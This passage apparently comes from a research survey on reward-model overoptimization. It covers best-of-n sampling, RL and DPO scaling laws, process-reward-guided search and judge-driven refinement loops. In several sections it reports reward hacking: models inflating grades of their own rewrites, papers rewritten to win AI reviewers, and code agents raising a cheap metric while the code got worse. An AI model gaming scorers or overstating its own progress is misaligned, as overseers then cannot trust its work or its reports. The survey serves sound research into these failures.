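The claim "peak out of reach" also requires that the search had not stopped at a peak, which is harder to establish. A search can level off because no neighbour scores higher, or because its method no longer finds the higher-scoring ones. The score curve looks the same in both cases. A search may also stop at a low peak, which can explain why two searches end at different scores.

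Experiments on image classifiers show that an attack can stop improving with more steps even when a stronger attack would lower accuracy further. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports attacks on a classifier trained to resist them. Giving the attack 100 steps lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. The evaluator used a sample of 1,000 images, but the sampling error of about 1.6 points is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

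Restarts also helped in a more recent comparison of image models, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). With three random starts per image, more attacks succeeded on every dataset. This is compatible with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that peaks have similar heights, because a slightly higher peak is enough to get an image misclassified if it was already close.

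For text, one can determine whether the final output is a peak by scoring all its neighbours. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a three-token answer has about 768,000 neighbours that differ by one token, three times as many texts as Christian and colleagues scored for a single question on that model. The check matters for their results because their search need not end at a peak. They had to modify the search algorithm because the original tends to return to short strings it has already visited, which could never happen in a search that accepts only improvements.

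Checking a sample of neighbours is much weaker evidence of a peak than checking them all. If a search tries 10,000 random swaps on a 100-token text and none raises the score, up to 3 in 10,000 swaps could still raise it, at 95% confidence. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the text has 12.8 million neighbours, so more than 3,800 of them could score higher. A full check of a 2,048-token output with the same vocabulary takes about 262 million evaluations, or about a month at 100 evaluations per second.

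## How true quality and proxy score change as optimization increases

The gibberish experiments compared ordinary answers with the end product of a long search. To find out when a search stops improving quality, researchers measure quality at many points during the search, using a standard method introduced by Gao and colleagues. In their experiments and most later ones, quality rises at first and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. This is strong evidence that the proxy score decouples from quality, but the score's steady climb is much weaker evidence that reward models have no peaks.

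### Replacing human judges with a gold model

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project as their gold scorer. A language model wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller models that did little better than chance.

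They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling (with n up to 60,000) and, separately, reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They shifted all scores so the original model's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

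This design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If people would disagree with the gold model, or if both networks make the same mistake, the gold score does not reflect the error. Gao and colleagues list both problems as limitations.

### The gold score rises and then falls

Two formulas with two coefficients each fit the gold scores well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
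- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how much the gold score rises per unit of distance, and b describes how quickly that rate falls. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which the gold score is highest. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the maximum is at d = a/(2b) and has a height of a²/(4b). (One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold score is back at its starting value of 0 at d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the maximum is at

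d = exp(a/b − 1),

with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1). The gold score is back at 0 at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. At n = 60,000, where d is 3.16, the score is still 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion samples to bring it down to 0. With these coefficients, best-of-n sampling can waste a lot of computing time but can't lower the gold score much in practice. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, so it can go much further past its maximum.

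These maxima are points on a curve of averages over many prompts and outputs, and the proxy score is still rising there, so they are not peaks in the hill-climbing sense.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the original model, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this problem, but the new formula extrapolated worse.

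Larger proxies have a smaller b, which moves the maximum further out. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the maximum from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Optimizing a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, improved the gold score less because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

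The two methods are hard to compare by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to achieve the same gain, and some changes to a model increase it without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same rise in gold score, but it eventually reached a higher gold score.

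### One riddle, up to 30,000 answers

Results vary a lot around the averages. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
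| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 samples the method picks the right answer, but with 30 it no longer does. The gold score then falls, recovers and ends at its highest value, so on this prompt it doesn't follow the smooth rise and fall of the averages. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows that a gold score isn't the same as true quality.

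The proxy score never falls because adding answers to a pool can't lower the highest score in it. Part of the rise in the proxy curve is therefore built into the method.

### Which errors make the gold score fall

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four types, and Gao and colleagues use two of them to interpret a and b.

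Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with an average of 0. Among outputs with a given proxy score,

average gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.5, outputs with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 average 4. The proxy overstates quality, but a higher proxy score still means higher average quality. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version for errors confined to a narrow range. Under either assumption, noise alone can't make the gold score fall. They suggest that noise explains why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy curve.

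Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the region that the training data covered and the link between proxy and quality weakens. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a search will then produce answers far too long to be useful. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this type to cause most of the decline that b describes. This is their interpretation, since the experiment doesn't measure the types separately.

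Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation. The contrast Kwa and colleagues drew between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors in policy training also holds when a search keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of quality, and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of the kept outputs eventually returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises, because nearly every extreme score is due to an extreme error.

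If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, average quality can fall back to its starting level under selection but not below it, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The same is true of best-of-n sampling. If the gold score falls below 0, as the formulas predict at large distances, the errors must be related to quality, and some of the worst outputs must receive some of the highest scores. The gibberish that outscored good answers is an example.

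Kwa and colleagues also used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores were roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails, though scores for random token sequences were less clear. They point out that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that errors in practice probably depend on quality. This makes the extremal explanation more plausible, but they didn't test the proxies that Gao and colleagues used.

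If the proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point, the rise in gold score stays within 2 points of the rise in proxy score, however much the search optimizes. The gap in Gao and colleagues' fits keeps growing, so an error of limited size can't explain it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) assumes instead that the proxy overestimates quality more and more as the policy moves away from the original model. It derives an upper limit on the gain in gold score that has a term proportional to d minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. If that divergence is close to d², the limit has the same shape as the best-of-n formula.

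### The same shape without a separate reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself to make the preferred answer in each comparison more likely and the rejected one less likely. The new and original models together define an implicit score for every text, β·log(new probability / original probability).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method, which controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as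 the KL divergence, which measures drift, increased. Models with a loose limit on drift often performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The formula d(a − b·log d) fit these win rates with about half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the log formula, so the data don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas is better.

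Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to texts that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, and the training data contain only two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives C almost every time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Ordinary reward models are similarly unconstrained far from their training data.

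Other studies have also found that true quality rises and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for standard best-of-n sampling from language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, and found that as n grows, selection increasingly favours candidates whose scores are too optimistic. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns that are possible in principle: true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

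### Why a rising proxy curve reveals little about peaks

Gao and colleagues found the proxy score much harder to describe than the gold score. For best-of-n sampling, the proxy curve looked linear in d, but it bends slightly downward and a linear fit worked badly. The gold-score formulas underestimated the proxy score at high KL divergence. For both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the proxy score eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. They left a better explanation to future work.

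A proxy score that is still rising after 60,000 samples doesn't show that the reward model has no peaks, because the best of n independent draws from any normal distribution rises in the same way. The best draw averages roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, or 3.7 at n = 1,000 and 4.7 at n = 60,000. This approximation is slightly too high, and the table gives more exact values. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the bound introduced earlier. The bound is exact if no two outputs have the same score and each output is very unlikely.

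| n | KL divergence | d | Average best of n normal draws | Average divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.28 | 1.35 |

The last column barely changes, so the best score is almost proportional to d. This calculation uses no reward model or landscape. It doesn't reproduce the slight downward bend, but it would if the score distribution had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues' scores for chat-model texts differed from a normal distribution in this way, with a longer tail on the low side.

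Best-of-n sampling depends only on how often each score occurs, not on which texts are neighbours. Take the eight strings of three letters that use only A and B, all equally likely, and give them the scores 1 to 8 in two ways:

- **One peak.** Start at 1, then add 4 if the first letter is B, 2 if the second is B and 1 if the third is B. Changing any A to a B raises the score, so the only peak is BBB.
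- **Four peaks.** Give the scores 5 to 8 to the strings with an even number of Bs, and 1 to 4 to the others. Changing one letter always turns an even number of Bs into an odd one, so all four high-scoring strings are peaks.

The best of n random draws has the same average proxy score in both cases for every n (5.81 when n = 2). A curve of proxy score against n therefore can't show whether a landscape has one peak or half its strings are peaks.

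The same is true of an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so its average score also depends only on how often each score occurs. In real training, a network adjusts its weights gradually and may get stuck, but a smooth rise in the average score still wouldn't show whether individual texts have better neighbours.

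There is also a limit on how fast any method can raise the proxy score as d grows. Mroueh derives it from a standard inequality about KL divergence. Let K be the KL divergence of the new policy from the original one, and suppose that the original policy's scores are normal with standard deviation σ. For every positive number t, the inequality gives

gain in average score ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K), or about 1.41·σ·d. In the normal example, best-of-n sampling at n = 60,000 already gets within 5% of this limit. The limit holds for distributions with tails no heavier than normal and for every method, including one given the location of every peak. So when the original model's scores are roughly normal, a nearly optimal method produces a proxy score that grows in proportion to d.

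Many current models have a final normalization layer that caps the score, which Mroueh overlooks in calling bounded scores unrealistic because a linear layer computes them. But the cap is too high to affect the curves. With the illustrative cap of 64 used earlier, the bounded-score version of the limit allows a gain of 220 points at n = 1,000, which is more than the 128-point width of the whole range. Taking more samples won't get best-of-n near the cap either, since with normally distributed scores, finding an output ten standard deviations above average would take about 10^23 samples.

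High-scoring texts that the original model would almost never write barely affect these curves. Kwa and colleagues used a token-swapping search against the Starling reward model and found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. The chat model's probability of writing this sequence was about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, more than best-of-n sampling has at n = 60,000, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A plot against d would therefore look the same whether such a text is a peak or a point from which the score could keep rising.

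The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling can overstate it, which places points too far to the right on the horizontal axis. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs that have different scores. The KL divergence can then never exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 10 at n = 60,000. The formula is nearly exact for long answers because each one is so unlikely, but a short answer such as "a sponge" may come up many times in 60,000 tries, and the formula is then too high. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) doesn't use its own earlier KL fits as quantitative evidence, because its authors could not fully reconstruct how they had processed the horizontal coordinates.

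### How training data limit the gain

The limit σ√(2K) applies to any score, including the gold score, so a developer might hope to keep gaining quality by allowing more divergence. To gain in gold score, though, a policy has to know which outputs are good, and it learns this from a limited number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

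√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows.

Their proof starts from a simplified world with a fixed list of possible responses. Each response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The original policy knows nothing about the scores. The upper limit then follows from two separate arguments:

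1. By the inequality above, a policy with KL divergence K can't gain more than σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data reveal nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response among those 2M, about 2pM on average. The expected score of the best of that many draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. With p = 0.01, the second limit is 2.3 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits are equal at K = 8.7, and increasing the KL budget beyond that doesn't raise the maximum possible gain.

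To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. The policy draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the best. Its KL divergence is at most K, because picking one of e^K items adds at most log e^K to the divergence. Its gain has the same form as the upper limit, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so for large budgets and datasets the gain and the upper limit differ by a factor of at most about √2. The result also holds, with a smaller constant, when annotators sometimes choose the worse answer, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

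A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold scorer. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The team sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n sampling for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. They fitted these scores with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M, and tried several functions. The table shows the share of the variation that each fit explained for the smallest proxy. The last column uses labels with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed about a third of them.

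| Function of M | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy they aren't enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When scaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

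The numbers of prompts and training steps grew along with the amount of data. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and took one step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and took 500 steps. Gao and colleagues had found that using four times as much data brought an improvement but going through the same data four times did not. So the number of steps is probably not the main cause, but the variety of prompts could be.

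The theory explains why true quality has a ceiling, but not why it declines with further optimization. In the proof, each response's proxy score is the best possible estimate of its gold score given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy score therefore equals its average gold score, so a larger KL budget never makes the best policy worse. Trained reward models don't estimate gold scores this well, and their errors on unfamiliar outputs make extremal Goodhart possible.

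Aouad and colleagues treat responses as independent draws, so in their model the score of one text gives no information about the score of another that differs by a single word. The model has no neighbourhoods and therefore no peaks, yet it predicts fairly well how much real networks gain from more data, even though the gold scores of real responses weren't exactly normally distributed. One can thus predict the gains from sampling without knowing which texts are neighbours. The measured curves for best-of-n sampling and policy training show that true quality decouples from proxy score, at least on average over many prompts. They don't show whether a high-scoring text has a higher-scoring neighbour, because neither method moves through a text's neighbours one edit at a time.

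## Stepwise search on text against a learned scorer

The argument about missing peaks concerns a search that improves one output over many steps. In some searches of this kind, a language model repeatedly rewrites a draft to raise its score from a grader. Others build the solution to a mathematics problem one step at a time, or repeatedly alter the best programs found so far. In theory, such a search can raise the score much further than best-of-n sampling can with the same number of candidates, but in practice the proxy score often stopped rising within a few steps, sometimes on an output no better than the first.

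### Why gains can add up

Suppose each edit to a text changes its score by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of earlier edits. At each of ten steps, a search makes two edited versions of the current text and keeps the better one. The better of two draws averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the search gains about 5.6 points on average after scoring 20 versions. If it instead makes 20 different edits to the original text and keeps the best, it gains only about 1.9 points on average, because the expected best of n draws grows roughly like √(2 log n). Gaining 5.6 points this way would take about 65 million edits.

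The stepwise search gets further because each step starts from the candidate kept in the previous one. It also moves away from the original model faster. Keeping the better of two candidates shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. These divergences add up if the steps are independent, so a hundred steps give a total of about 19, compared with about 10 for best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000.

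This depends on each edit's effect being independent of the current score. On the random landscape discussed earlier, each edit replaces the score with an unrelated draw, so ten rounds of two candidates do no better than one round of 20. A language model's rewrites may fall between these two cases, because each one can drift back towards the model's usual style. If 90% of the text's lead over an average text survives each rewrite, and the search always moves to the better of the two new versions, ten steps gain 3.7 points and no number of steps gains more than 5.6.

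The search also accumulates scoring errors. If half the variance in an edit's effect on the score comes from independent errors, only about half of the 5.6 points is real improvement, as in regressional Goodhart. Quality stops rising if the search runs out of edits that improve the text while edits that only raise the score remain.

### Drafts rewritten for a judge

In a common loop, one language model writes a draft, another grades it and suggests changes, and the first rewrites it. The grader, or judge, is usually a general language model with written instructions rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, but its grade is also a proxy score.

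Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrite 23 college application essays five times, acting as both writer and judge. Three people graded each version from 1 to 10 using the judge's rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. GPT-3.5's grades rose far above the human grades and then flattened, while the human grades fell in the last round. GPT-4 also graded the intermediate versions too generously, but the human grades for its essays were rising towards the end.

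A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw only one essay at a time gave grades close to the human ones, so the inflated grades depended on the conversation as well as the essay. The gap between the inflated grades and the human ones appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. A search against a judge that sees earlier drafts doesn't climb a fixed landscape, because an essay's score depends on the drafts that came before it.

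Pan and colleagues' loop kept every rewrite, whatever its grade. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran ten steps of hill climbing, accepting a rewrite only if the model's own grade improved. Translations started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. The grades GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave their own translations improved, but scores from BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, didn't show that progress. A graduate student graded 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model before and after the ten steps and found no measurable improvement. GPT-4's grades for these translations were too high by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end.

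One sentence in the data is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as being about four rats that had no diabetes but had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave the translation −11. Two rewrites changed a few words, such as "added" to "elaborated", but kept the mistake. The human rater still gave −11, while GPT-4 now gave 0. Since 0 is the highest possible grade, the search had reached a peak at a wrong translation.

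The same loop did improve results on a task where errors were easy to spot. Models had to write a text using about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and in about 20% by the fifth step. After that, true performance levelled off, and by then the model's estimates of its own progress were well above its true progress.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) held quality nearly constant while a search rewrote research papers for an AI reviewer. The search could change only the presentation, such as the abstract, related work and discussion, and not the experiments, equations or numbers. It kept a revision only if the reviews improved on those of the best version so far. In at most eight rounds, the average grade rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. Clearer writing may deserve some of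 that gain, but Yang and colleagues found that ordinary polishing doesn't explain the effect.

In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 papers over five rounds of AI review, and the average grade rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. Grades from a second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also rose. This is evidence of real improvement, although the second reviewer might reward the same presentation as the first. Choosing each paper's best-graded revision also inflates the average somewhat.

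*HLER* (2026), an automated system for economics research, has a reviewer that grades separate aspects of a paper. Over 12 runs, the average grade rose from 4.8 to 6.3, with clarity gaining 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3. That pattern is plausible, since rewriting can make a paper clearer but rarely makes its idea new. No independent reviewer confirmed these grades.

### Solutions built one step at a time

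A process reward model scores partial solutions, so a search can drop a bad line of reasoning before it is finished. In beam search, a language model writes several possible next steps, and the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and repeats until the solutions are complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. The table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling on competition problems, in percentage points. One scorer judged whether each step was correct, and the other estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer.

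| Scorer | Problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of steps | easiest | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Correctness of steps | hardest | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Chance of success | easiest | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Chance of success | hardest | +7.0 | −23.9 |

Beam search still solved more problems as the number of solutions grew, but independent sampling improved faster. When Yu and colleagues increased only the number of candidates per step, beam search sometimes solved fewer problems. To find the cause, they completed each discarded partial solution several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the second scorer, the search had discarded a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer.

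Their measure favours independent sampling because it doesn't require picking the correct solution out of the 32. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared methods that return one answer, on 23 sets of problems. Picking the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, and beam search gave about 72%. A search that kept only the top candidate at each step reached 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with twenty. None of the tree searches was significantly better than best-of-n, and all used more computation. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the scorer passed over a correct solution on about 7% of problems.

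Scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models a learned score as the true value plus a limited bias and random noise. Suppose that each step offers one partial solution that can still succeed and one dead end, that the good one's true value exceeds the dead end's by twice the noise's standard deviation, and that the bias is zero. The good one then gets the higher score 92% of the time, and a search that keeps only one candidate still has a good partial solution after ten steps 44% of the time. With seven dead ends per step, these figures drop to 71% and 3%. Extra candidates help when they include new good ones, but they hurt when they only add dead ends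 that noise might rank first. A search that keeps several candidates at each step is less likely to fail, because that many dead ends must outrank every good one, but it can still fail.

Stepwise search can fail even when the step scores contain no errors, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs such a case for beam search. This can happen when the score is an average over possible continuations. Suppose one opening always leads to a mediocre answer worth 0.5, and another leads to a perfect answer worth 1 one time in ten and otherwise to an answer worth 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so the search drops the only route to the best answer.

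These searches end when a solution is complete, whether or not the score could still rise, so they aren't evidence about peaks. They do give good evidence that errors accumulate over repeated selections.

### Evolving programs and prompts

An evolutionary search keeps the best of a group of candidates and has a language model write variations on them. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes such a search on four small Python tasks. In each of twelve rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs, and the best two became the starting points for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured correctness.

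One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In the last round, the average score was 0.97 out of 1 in one run and 0.96 in the other, but the programs passed only two of the three hidden checks. In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. This gap between scores and test results appeared in the first round and persisted. The search therefore settled early on flawed programs that the judge scored highly, rather than drifting away from quality over many rounds. Scores were already close to 1, which left little room for further selection.

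The judge had cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve the task itself, it succeeded once in three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times, and with Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly while failing. On a second task, parsing durations, two runs produced 37 and 41 such programs, but both runs had recovered by the last round. The other two tasks showed no gap because Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start.

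Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, report better results from a loop with four candidates and three rounds. Their judge marks each requirement on a list as met or unmet, and the score is the share met. The share of outputs that met every requirement of a complex instruction was 72% for a single attempt and 95% with the loop. But on another of their benchmarks, the judge agent also gave the final grades, so a gap between score and quality could go unnoticed.

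A search can also edit a system's prompt, which affects every output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes one such edit that raised a judge's acceptance rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

### Where the climbs stopped

Few of these experiments ran until the proxy score stopped rising.

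| Search | Steps | Proxy score | Independent measure | Did the proxy score level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, essays by GPT-3.5 | 5 | rose far above human grades | human grades fell in the last round | yes |
| Xu and colleagues, translations by GPT-4 and Gemini | 10 | rose | no gain | no, the gap kept growing |
| Yang and colleagues, research papers | up to 8 | +1.21 out of 10 | scientific content held fixed | search ended by the eighth round |
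| *AppliedScientist*, research papers | 5 | 5.37 to 6.53 | second AI reviewer's grades rose | no, steady gains |
| *HLER*, economics papers | usually 2–3 | 4.8 to 6.3 | none | yes, in most runs |
| Gozel, merging intervals | 12 | about 0.97 out of 1 | two of three hidden checks passed | yes, near the maximum |

As with the earlier searches, a flat score doesn't show that the output is a peak. Gozel's search tried only 96 programs, and such a search tests only the edits that a language model proposes, which are nearly always fluent. As Wahi points out, a language model typically gives every string some probability, but many strings are too unlikely to appear in a search of realistic size. An edit proposed once in 10,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 96 candidates. A text can thus be a peak for one proposer and still have thousands of better neighbours that the proposer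 never offers.

Using a language model to propose edits protects the search from some of the worst outputs. A model asked to improve an answer would rarely add the stray formatting marks that raised a word's score in Christian and colleagues' experiment. The protection weakens if the search also trains the model, as the searches that ended in high-scoring gibberish did, because its proposals then shift towards whatever scores well. Fluent edits can also raise only the proxy's score, as the rewritten research papers show.

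The scope of the edits matters too. Yang and colleagues compared their method, which rewrites the presentation of the whole paper, with an earlier one that could change only the abstract. Their method gained more in at most eight rounds than the earlier one did in 32 steps with eight candidates each. The earlier search may well have run out of useful changes to the abstract while many remained in the rest of the paper.

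Other refinement loops also stopped early. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) stops a chain of rewrites when a judge no longer prefers the new version, and few chains got past five rewrites. Without the judge, the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that loops guided by language-model judges rarely ran for many rounds and had no overall benefit, whichever judge was used. The judges' comments often focused on style, even when an answer was already correct.

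Successive edits by a language model apparently don't keep producing independent gains that add up as they do in the toy calculation. If they did, long searches would beat short ones by a wide margin. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five optimization tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each. The best number of iterations was often well below common practice, so it was better to spend the budget on more runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

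### Scores from running the output

For some tasks, a computer can check the output directly, for example by running a program on test cases or checking a formal proof, and the maximum score can be known. With ten tests there are only 11 possible scores, so a climber that accepts only improvements takes at most ten steps. A proof checker gives only pass or fail, so all failed proofs are on the same plateau and the climber can't tell which are nearly right.

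Search can keep improving a solution for longer when the check measures how good the solution is. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), language models spent four hours revising programs for optimization contests and received a score from running the program after each attempt. Their average performance rating rose by more than 400 points. One model's public score on a contest was still rising significantly midway through the run.

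An exact check can still be incomplete. All the interval programs in Gozel's experiment passed every visible test. Those tests included the intervals 1–2 and 2–3, which touch and should merge, but no case like 1–2 and 3–4, which should stay separate. The faulty programs merged both pairs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which AI agents repeatedly revised code, including code for graphics processors, using feedback from running it. It describes agents that improved a quick-to-compute measure of performance without improving the code under more realistic tests, and sometimes made the code worse.

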